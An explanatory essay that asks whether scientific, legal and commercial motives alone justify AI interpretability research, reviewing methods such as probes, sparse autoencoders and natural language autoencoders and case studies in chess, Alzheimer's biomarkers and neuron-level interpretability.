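# The case for interpretability research from science, law and commerce alone

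## What it means to understand a model's internals, and how to test a reason for doing so

Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside trained AI models. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through billions of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers examine the intermediate numbers and try to explain in human terms how they produce the output. A model's *internals* are these numbers and its *weights*, the values set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

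People in the field often defend interpretability research as a guard against catastrophe, because a dangerous AI system might hide its aims in what it writes but not in what it computes. There are at least six other reasons for the research. Scientists might learn from a model's internals, engineers might trace faults in them, and firms might use them to keep products reliable. In law, internals might supply the explanation that a person demands of an automated decision, evidence in a liability suit, or proof of bias in an audit. All six reasons would hold even if AI could never cause a catastrophe. It is harder to say whether they are strong enough to justify the research, because most of these purposes can also be pursued with methods that don't look inside the model.

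### Why a readable network is still opaque

Anyone can download an open model such as Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and print each of its roughly eight billion weights. The model is still opaque, because nobody decides what a given weight is for. Engineers only write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result. A network doesn't have the variable names or the plan that help a programmer understand someone else's code.

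Even a small network can be hard to understand. Sharkey and colleagues cite one that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total went past 12. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers recognised it only in retrospect.

For years, researchers tried to understand models by taking one neuron, a single number in one layer of the network, and seeing what activates it. They found that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap and each neuron helps represent many of them.

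Under Sharkey and colleagues' practical definition, a person understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets that person predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. A plausible explanation of the network does not count as understanding until someone has used it for one of these purposes.

### The main methods

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for each token, usually thousands of them, called an *activation* and written *h* below.

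A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name, such as "this text is in Russian". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction, and *h* lies further along it when the concept is more strongly present.

A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for one such concept. To build a probe for medical text, an engineer collects activations from medical and non-medical passages and fits a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b* so that

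score = w·h + b

comes out high for the medical ones and low for the rest. The product w·h means multiplying each number in *h* by its partner in *w* and adding up. With three numbers in place of thousands, h = (2, 0, −1), w = (1, 3, −2) and b = −1 give 2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 3, a positive score. Probes are cheap, but a probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. It also detects a correlation. A high score is evidence that the information is there, and leaves open whether the model makes any use of it.

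A *sparse autoencoder* needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a second network with two parts. The encoder converts *h* into a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few entries that are not. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f),

where the entries of *f* are never negative. The left-hand term penalises a poor copy and the right-hand term penalises a long list of active features. Raising λ gives shorter lists and worse copies. Lowering it improves the copy until no person could read the list. Someone, or another model, must then study the texts that activate each entry and give it a name, a step that can be difficult and that leaves gaps wherever the learned set has no entry for a concept.

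*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, typically by replacing *h* with h + αv, where *v* is a direction and α sets the strength. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a standard way to get *v*, which is to average the activations over contexts that contain the concept and subtract the average over contexts that do not. If the output changes as expected, the direction has some causal role, which a probe alone could not establish. However, the same paper cites evidence that how easy a feature is to read only weakly predicts how well it works for steering.

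The newest of these tools is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at the AI company Anthropic. It replaces the list of features with ordinary prose. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training pushes both to reduce the average of

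‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²,

so a description scores well if the activation can be recovered from it. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, the Anthropic versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activation, and steered with the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time. Anthropic has since used the tool in audits of its models before release.

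### Explanations after the fact, and models built to be simple

Much of what is called explainable AI doesn't examine a model's internals. A *post-hoc explanation* accounts for a single output after the model has produced it, often by varying the inputs. The best-known example is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). To explain why a classifier put a message in some category, LIME deletes random words from the message and records how the classifier's answer shifts. It then fits a simple sum in which a handful of words each get a positive or negative number, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original message. Formally, it picks from a family of simple models the *g* that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between *g* and the real model *f* in the neighbourhood π of the message, and Ω is the complexity of *g*.

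Studying a model without access to its internals can work very well. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a classifier that told newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on data it had not seen. The words behind one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers found that the classifier was useless outside that dataset.

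SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is the other common tool of this kind. It gives each input an importance value for one prediction, using a rule from game theory that shares out a joint result by averaging what each player adds. But Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) point out in *Interpretability as Alignment* that a developer can manipulate SHAP so that harmless inputs appear to matter while the model relies on sensitive ones.

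The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin sharply criticizes the practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that an explanation that matched a complicated model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its user does not know where. Even an explanation that matches the outputs may misdescribe their cause. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS might have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data, and ProPublica could not distinguish these possibilities from the fitted model. The missing property is called *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation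 describes what actually caused the output.

Rudin proposes building models that are simple from the start. A three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, most 130-item forms will contain an error. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful columns.

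I find no such escape for language models in this literature, and Rudin does not claim one.

Nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate contracts or repair software. Even *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey sympathetic to simple models, lists disentangling neural networks among ten unsolved challenges. But where a simple model would do the job, it may be best to replace the opaque one, so a case for studying the opaque model's internals must also show that this is better than replacing it. Rudin's complaint about imperfect copies also applies to sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, which are themselves imperfect copies.

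### One word, several aims

Disputes about whether a method "works" often arise because people mean different things by "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that authors called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that they were using the word for several distinct ideas. Some wanted grounds for trust, some wanted hints about causes in the world, and others wanted fair decisions or useful information for a human decision-maker. They also had different properties in mind. A model might be transparent because a person could work through the whole calculation, or because each part had a plain meaning. Neither is true of a human brain, yet people explain their decisions and listeners find the explanations useful. Lipton advised anyone who claims interpretability to fix a definition and show that the method meets it.

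Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretability is often unnecessary. Machines sort letters by postal code without giving explanations, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown the system to be good enough. They argue that people need interpretability when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. A bank can measure how often its model predicts default correctly, but it may have no complete formula for fairness.

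They also noted that different users need different things. A scientist wants general patterns and may have days to study them, while a rejected loan applicant wants the reason for one decision, and a doctor at a bedside has little time for either. In their scheme, the strongest evidence comes from real users doing the real task. Experiments on simplified tasks are easier to run, and formal proxies such as the length of a rule list are easier still to use, but a proxy is useful only to the extent that earlier work has tied it to something people need. A sparse autoencoder could therefore do well on a proxy and help a biologist but be useless to the loan applicant.

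### Four premises and the baseline test

Any argument for interpretability research from one of the six motives needs four premises:

1. The need is real.
2. Internals supply something that black-box methods do not, or supply it more cheaply.
3. Current or foreseeable methods are faithful enough for that use.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.

Understanding a model's internals can be less necessary than it seems. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats the opacity of medical models as a problem only to the extent that it interferes with making sure a model works on new patients and helping clinicians decide well with it. A hospital that could do both through trials would have little need for an explanation.

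Advocates skip the premise about black-box methods more often than any other. A *black-box method* is any test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including the reasoning it writes out before an answer. The *baseline test* is whether reading a model's internals does a job better or more cheaply than the best method that does not read them.

In an invented example, a model has 100 faults. Testers who see only its outputs find 90, and adding tools that read its internals raises the total to 93. Interpretability gets credit for only 3 faults, because the testers would have found the other 90 anyway. The internal tools might find 60 faults when used alone, but if 57 of those were among the 90, the credit would still be 3. The comparison should also use equal budgets, since the testers might have found the 3 by spending the same extra money on more output tests. However, those 3 could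 be the most expensive faults of all, and a tool that found the same 90 for a tenth of the price would pass the test without finding anything new.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran something close to this test on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 tries. When an automated investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. The researchers collected many such edits and asked a separate model to predict which ones changed the behaviour. One version of the predictor saw only the transcript. Others could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The predictor did no better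 with any of these tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The study did not test steering, because the predictors could read activations but not alter them. Anyone with access to the model could also have simply tried each edit. Similar tools do help in "auditing games", where researchers train a hidden quirk into a model and ask an investigator to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it puts concepts into the activations that appear nowhere in the text, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. That seems a good reason to give less weight to success on planted faults than on ordinary ones.

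The baseline also rises as models get better at reading text, so a tool that passes the baseline test this year can fail it next year. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess facts about the writer of a text, such as native language or historical period. It did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But when they gave the text alone to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, it was far more accurate, which left the descriptions less to add.

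How faithful an explanation must be depends on its use. An engineer who will check a hint before acting on it can tolerate many false ones, but a court cannot. Natural language autoencoders can reconstruct activations well from false descriptions, because nothing in their training objective requires the text to be accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes one that was started with wholly implausible descriptions. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal kind, while 99.3% of its statements remained implausible. Ordinary starting descriptions give much better results, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased during training. The word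 "foreseeable" in the premise allows for improvements to the method. Bazzani and Mossing made such claims more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, which is too many to run it on each token of a long transcript. A full investigation using Karvonen and colleagues' prompt-editing method, which doesn't need the model's internals, cost about one to two dollars. Outsiders who want to study a model's internals must also obtain *white-box access*, the permission and means to inspect them, and companies that sell closed models have reasons to refuse.

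### What "alone" means

Asking whether science, law and commerce alone justify the research means judging the six motives without giving any weight to catastrophe. Ordinary harm still counts, including deaths from a faulty medical device. In the invented case above, the 3 extra faults are therefore valued by the harm they would do to a patient, a customer or a firm, without considering the possibility that one of them was an AI system plotting to take over.

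The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts thinks interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer, and in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he advises colleagues to diversify away from that goal. Yet most of the money and talent behind the newest tools came from Anthropic, whose interpretability team describes its purpose in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* as planning for a future of safe AI. That history is irrelevant to whether a bank or a biologist should pay for the tools, but it matters for predicting what would happen to the research if banks and biologists became its main customers. Safety therefore comes up again only in the discussion of where the six motives lead.

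## Scientific knowledge: learning from a model and learning about models

Defences of interpretability as science often conflate two claims. The first is that trained models have learned facts about chess, DNA or disease that nobody knows, and that researchers can extract them by reading the models' internals. The second is that neural networks are worth understanding in themselves, as cells and stars are.

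The claims need different evidence. A biologist who wants a new fact about Alzheimer's disease should use whatever method finds it most efficiently, so the baseline test applies in full. A researcher who wants to know how a network computes has to look inside it, so looking inside passes the baseline test automatically. But that researcher needs an accurate account of the network, while a good hint is enough for the biologist.

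### Chess ideas that grandmasters lacked

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games, and it plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

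They treated an idea as a direction *v* in the activations. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, so for any position the researchers had the line of play it preferred and several weaker lines. They looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T.

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation *t* moves into the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the corresponding activation in a weaker line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising that sum pushes most entries to zero, which keeps the idea simple. In practice the inequality needs a margin, since v = 0 satisfies it as written. When AlphaZero plays to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

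A search like this produces many directions, most of them familiar or useless. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then checked whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each idea. This version chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the positions tested. The researchers trained it on some positions that exemplified the idea and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

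A novelty test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns in grandmasters' games and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept the direction only if AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate reconstruction. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four of the ideas. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without labels or explanations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the continuations and 24 of 51 afterward. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 5 of 12, from 4 to 7 of 12, from 3 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

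One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, where a black pawn attacked it, and then retreated to e3. The detour took an extra move, but it drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king's defenses. Several moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six, and had the better position, though the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

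Four players is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Of the 13 ideas, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these results, given their net gain of 11 puzzles. The gain probably still exceeds chance, but by a much smaller margin than the published figure implies.

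A more serious gap is that the grandmasters had no control group. The researchers did run a control for the pupil networks, which learned faster from positions chosen with a concept direction than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters might have improved because an hour with AlphaZero's solutions made them more willing to consider strange moves, a possibility the researchers themselves raise. A fair comparison would use puzzles picked without AlphaZero's internals, such as positions where a strong and a weak version of it choose different moves. Grandmasters have studied engines' moves for decades, and nobody has yet shown that they learn more from examples chosen using activations.

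### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood that carry traces of the cells they came from. The company Prima Mente trained a model, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, including methylation, the chemical tags that help switch genes on and off. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* describes versions with up to 7 billion weights. With an added classifier, the largest version can detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, but the company did not know what in the blood it was responding to.

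Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company, which sells interpretability tools, tried to find out. The classifier was trained on data from 81 people, about half of them with a diagnosis, and the patients and healthy controls were similar in age and sex. Goodfire's researchers started with probes on the model's last layer. The probes could recover a fragment's methylation and length, but less information about where in the genome it came from.

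A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects, so the researchers next trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. They ranked its features by influence using gradients, which measure how much the diagnosis would shift if a feature became slightly more active. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. They had expected methylation to dominate because earlier work linked it to Alzheimer's.

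They then built a much simpler classifier without Pleiades. Seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 candidate inputs. The researchers redrew the training set at random 100 times and kept the inputs that were useful in at least 90 of the draws. They put the eleven that remained into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

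The simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate cohort. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The same procedure gave 0.55 with methylation measures and 0.54 with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. All three kinds of measure together gave 0.84.

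With only 25 people, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the two overlap. Fragment length seems to carry some signal about who is ill, but it is far less certain that it carries more than methylation.

The word "novel" in the title also needs qualifying. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a review from August 2025, reports earlier work that found notable differences between patients and healthy people in how their DNA breaks into fragments, although Goodfire presents the systematic use of fragment patterns for Alzheimer's as unexplored. Fragment patterns were already an active field in cancer detection, and extending them to another disease is a natural step that researchers could think of without a neural network.

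Outside evidence on the biology is mixed. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which covers 1,446 people and measured fragments directly by sequencing the DNA, reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645. In *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, 35 patients had a median fragment length of 167 base pairs (the letters of DNA) and 35 controls had 165, a difference well within chance. Goodfire's result could still hold, because a median over the whole sample can hide differences in particular regions, but the finding rules out the simple explanation that patients' DNA breaks into shorter pieces everywhere. Victor Velculescu and Akshaya Annapragada of Johns Hopkins, who develop blood tests based on fragment patterns, told The Pathologist in *Diagnostics Explores the Fragmentome* (2026) that their own results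 for neurodegenerative disease are preliminary.

According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, experimental validation is under way and a publication will follow. Neither company seems to have published a replication yet.

Goodfire describes the contribution of the model's internals as "hypothesis triage", meaning that the researchers learned from reading the model which of many possible signals to test first. Once somebody suspects fragment length, testing it takes a spreadsheet and a logistic regression. Triage is much more valuable when each test takes weeks in a laboratory than when a computer can try three families of measurements in an afternoon, which is roughly what the comparison with methylation and cell types involved.

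### Mostly known biology in DNA and protein models

The largest interpretability efforts in biology have so far found mainly things that biologists already knew. Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, trained on genomes from across the tree of life. Brixi and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained a sparse autoencoder on it with help from Goodfire. Some of the features matched boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, while others matched sites where proteins bind to DNA or structures in the proteins that genes encode.

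One feature in Evo 2 was active on prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. It was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR immune systems. Evo 2 was trained only to predict the next letter of DNA, without labels for any of these sequences. The feature suggests that the model had learned something like a general representation of viral origin.

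Simon and Zou did similar work on the protein model ESM-2 in *InterPLM* (2024). Their sparse autoencoders found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer, which corresponded to as many as 143 known biological concepts. In a few cases, a feature that marks a known protein motif was also active on a protein without that label, and the database seemed to have omitted it. Filling such gaps is useful to biologists, although it adds new examples of known motifs rather than new motifs.

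The bias toward known biology comes partly from the method. Researchers name a feature by matching it against existing annotations, so a feature that matches none of them stays unnamed. It could be a discovery, an artefact of the autoencoder, or a quirk of the training data, and researchers cannot tell which from the activations alone. This difficulty does not arise with AlphaZero, because chess players can learn an unnamed idea by studying positions. A molecular biologist has to run an experiment to find out, and needs some reason to choose one unnamed feature out of thousands.

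### Whether what the model uses is real

All of these studies infer something about the world from something about a model. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that the main obstacle to learning from a model is *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. A classifier that detects skin cancer from photographs can support understanding even if it is opaque, because dermatologists already know that a lesion's appearance reflects the disease. A classifier that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces supports very little understanding, because no comparable evidence connects faces with orientation, and the model may be picking up grooming or camera angles.

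On Sullivan's view, a perfect explanation of the Alzheimer's classifier would leave the biological question open. Even if the classifier relies on fragment length, length might differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's. When blood stands too long before processing, white cells burst and release longer DNA, so a clinic that processed patients' samples more slowly than the comparison group's would create a difference. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* reports that fragment patterns also shift with age and with vascular and inflammatory disease, which are common in people who get Alzheimer's.

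Goodfire's researchers converted each person's measurements into ranks to reduce differences between laboratory batches. They also tested the final classifier on Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. This suggests that it doesn't respond to brain disease in general, but it could still be detecting vascular disease or a difference in how the Alzheimer's samples were handled. Goodfire acknowledges this and leaves the biological mechanism to later experiments.

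Even a real signal may not be a cause. Short fragments in the blood could be a reliable sign of Alzheimer's and still be only debris from cells that the disease has killed. A doctor could then use them for diagnosis, but they would be no use to a company looking for a drug target, because changing them would do nothing for the patient. Steering can establish that a feature causes the model's output, but it cannot establish what causes the disease in the brain.

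Chess avoids most of these problems because its rules define the game completely. If AlphaZero correctly calculates that a plan wins, the plan also wins on a real board. AlphaZero is therefore a good demonstration that knowledge can pass from a network's activations to a person, but it is weak evidence of how easily this would happen in medicine.

### When scientists can check the answer anyway

If scientists have to check a model's results against the world anyway, it is reasonable to ask how much the model's internals matter. Eamon Duede raises this objection in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023). Philosophers of science have long distinguished how a scientist comes upon an idea from how the scientist justifies it. A sound experiment can justify an idea that came from a dream. Duede argues that scientists often use neural networks as a source of ideas that they then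 justify by ordinary means, and that opacity does little harm in that role.

One of Duede's examples comes from mathematics. Researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot from a list of others, then measured which of these the prediction was most sensitive to. This drew their attention to a few properties. They formed a conjecture, found it was wrong, corrected it and proved the new version. The proof does not depend on the network. The example also supports interpretability a little, since the researchers needed to know which inputs mattered, but a crude measure of sensitivity was enough.

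Prima Mente's plans fit Duede's account. GEN reports that the company has put Pleiades into a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom and gives its success rate for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's as 89%, or 97% when doctors add the leading protein tests. If these rates hold up in new patients, clinics can use Pleiades for diagnosis even if nobody can explain how it works. Grote makes the same point about medical models in general.

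The objection has been stronger since 2026, because language models now produce new mathematical results and write them out as proofs, and a program such as Lean can verify every step. A mathematician can read the proof and ask the model to explain anything that is hard to follow, so reading the model's activations would be a slow way to learn something it can state.

A proof shows that a theorem is true but seldom shows why its author tried that approach first. If a model can reliably predict which approaches will work, mathematicians would want to learn how, and that knowledge might exist only in the model's activations. Schut and colleagues looked for something similar in chess. But the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since tools for reading activations added nothing to what a predictor could already learn from the transcript.

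The case for extracting knowledge is therefore much stronger for models that don't produce language. Pleiades and Evo 2 take in DNA and return DNA or numbers, so researchers can't ask them what patterns they have learned.

Even so, black-box methods can be used to study them. Biologists routinely change one letter of a DNA sequence at a time and record the effect on a model's prediction. With Pleiades, a researcher could alter the fragments' lengths but not their methylation rates, or do the reverse, and see which change affects the diagnosis. That experiment would provide direct evidence about Goodfire's conclusion without an autoencoder. But someone must first think of length as a candidate, which is the best argument for tools that propose features automatically. Examining the model's internals may be the only practical way to find a signal that no one would think to vary.

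### Learning about networks: are single neurons readable?

Neural networks would be strange and important even if they contained no new facts, and some findings about them are interesting in the way that findings in biology are. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, and that many of these concepts became readable during the same stretch of training in which its opening play developed quickly. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it had apparently arrived at some of the same ideas as people independently.

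In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the resemblance weakened in the deeper layers of a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster strength. The early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive the network's best play. The network may drop human concepts as it computes a move, or it may keep them in a form that the probes could not read.

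A science of such objects depends on their having parts that a person can study. For several years most researchers thought that single neurons were the wrong parts. The superposition hypothesis explains why. In a space of *d* dimensions only *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but a vast number can be nearly so. Two directions chosen at random overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d = 10,000. A network could therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons, with only slight interference, as long as few concepts are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. If large networks do the same, researchers can learn almost nothing from one neuron and must first separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder.

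In autumn 2026 Goodfire's researchers disputed this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata presented as a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread its own early evidence. Some of that evidence came from Cammarata and Chris Olah, who in 2019 found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where a detector for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car concept among unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later layer reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

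InceptionV1's last layer had seemed hopeless, with almost no neurons that a person could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that have since become standard, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for cars where a larger version had separate neurons for many kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated concepts. This is hard to reconcile with superposition, which predicts more arbitrary mixing as a network gets smaller.

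For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron's poles are its strongly positive and strongly negative values, which can mean different things.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. By comparison, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The remaining oddities in Qwen3-32B mostly seem to come from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Seen only at the end of training, it would look like an arbitrary mixture.

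In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero each time it ran. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of what the model does on ordinary text therefore seems to depend on the small share of neurons that are strongly active at that moment, which are also the easiest to describe.

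The researchers next had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing text that activates the neuron from random text. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

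These are good results, and the second test is much more demanding than the first. Telling a passage about Colorado from random text is easy, and a description could pass the first test while missing that the neuron responds only to Colorado's cities, or only to its name. Repairing damage requires knowing when the neuron is active and how strongly. Keeping 7.8% of neuron activations can still leave many, such as 7,800 if a model computes 100,000 for a token. The 2.9% average rise in loss could be spread evenly or fall heavily on a few kinds of text.

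In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) develops that last point, arguing that the results depend on which texts the researchers used and that interpretability matters most on unusual texts. The reply suggests testing several kinds, including patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, nonsense, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. testingthewaters also asks whether an explanation of a neuron tells anyone more than reading the prompt would. The reply contains no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the neurons become unreadable on such texts.

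Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies examine different parts of the network. Goodfire's neurons are inside each layer, at a point where the network applies a separate operation to each number. Many sparse autoencoders are trained instead on the activations passed between layers, where the network doesn't treat each number separately in this way. When Simon and Zou looked at individual numbers in ESM-2's layer outputs, they found at most 46 per layer that matched a known concept, compared with thousands of features from their autoencoder. Individual neurons within layers could therefore be interpretable even if the activations between layers still need to be separated into features.

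If Cammarata is right even about most neurons, research would take less work, because nobody would need to train a second network before starting or worry whether it had copied the original accurately. Rudin's complaint about imperfect copies would be much weaker, though a description of a neuron is still a summary that can be wrong.

### Several explanations for one network

A science of networks also needs explanations that can be checked against the facts. Suppose two teams explain the same network in incompatible ways and both explanations pass every test. Then either the teams have not found out how the network works, or the question has no single answer.

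Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that this can happen. They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour. A single part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internals under the standard causal tests. Researchers who work on large models normally find one explanation that passes and publish it, so they would not notice the others.

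Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, which is that the features they find depend partly on their random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in those values. In one large example, on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both versions. The remaining features may still describe something about the model, just as two maps can divide a city into different districts. But before spending a year on an unnamed feature in Evo 2, a biologist should check whether a second autoencoder also finds it.

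Native neurons avoid this problem, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same ones, but they don't avoid the more general problem that findings depend on the observer's judgment. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. One researcher could call these two unrelated functions, while another could call them one, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". Cammarata concedes that the share of neurons with one function depends on where the observer sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

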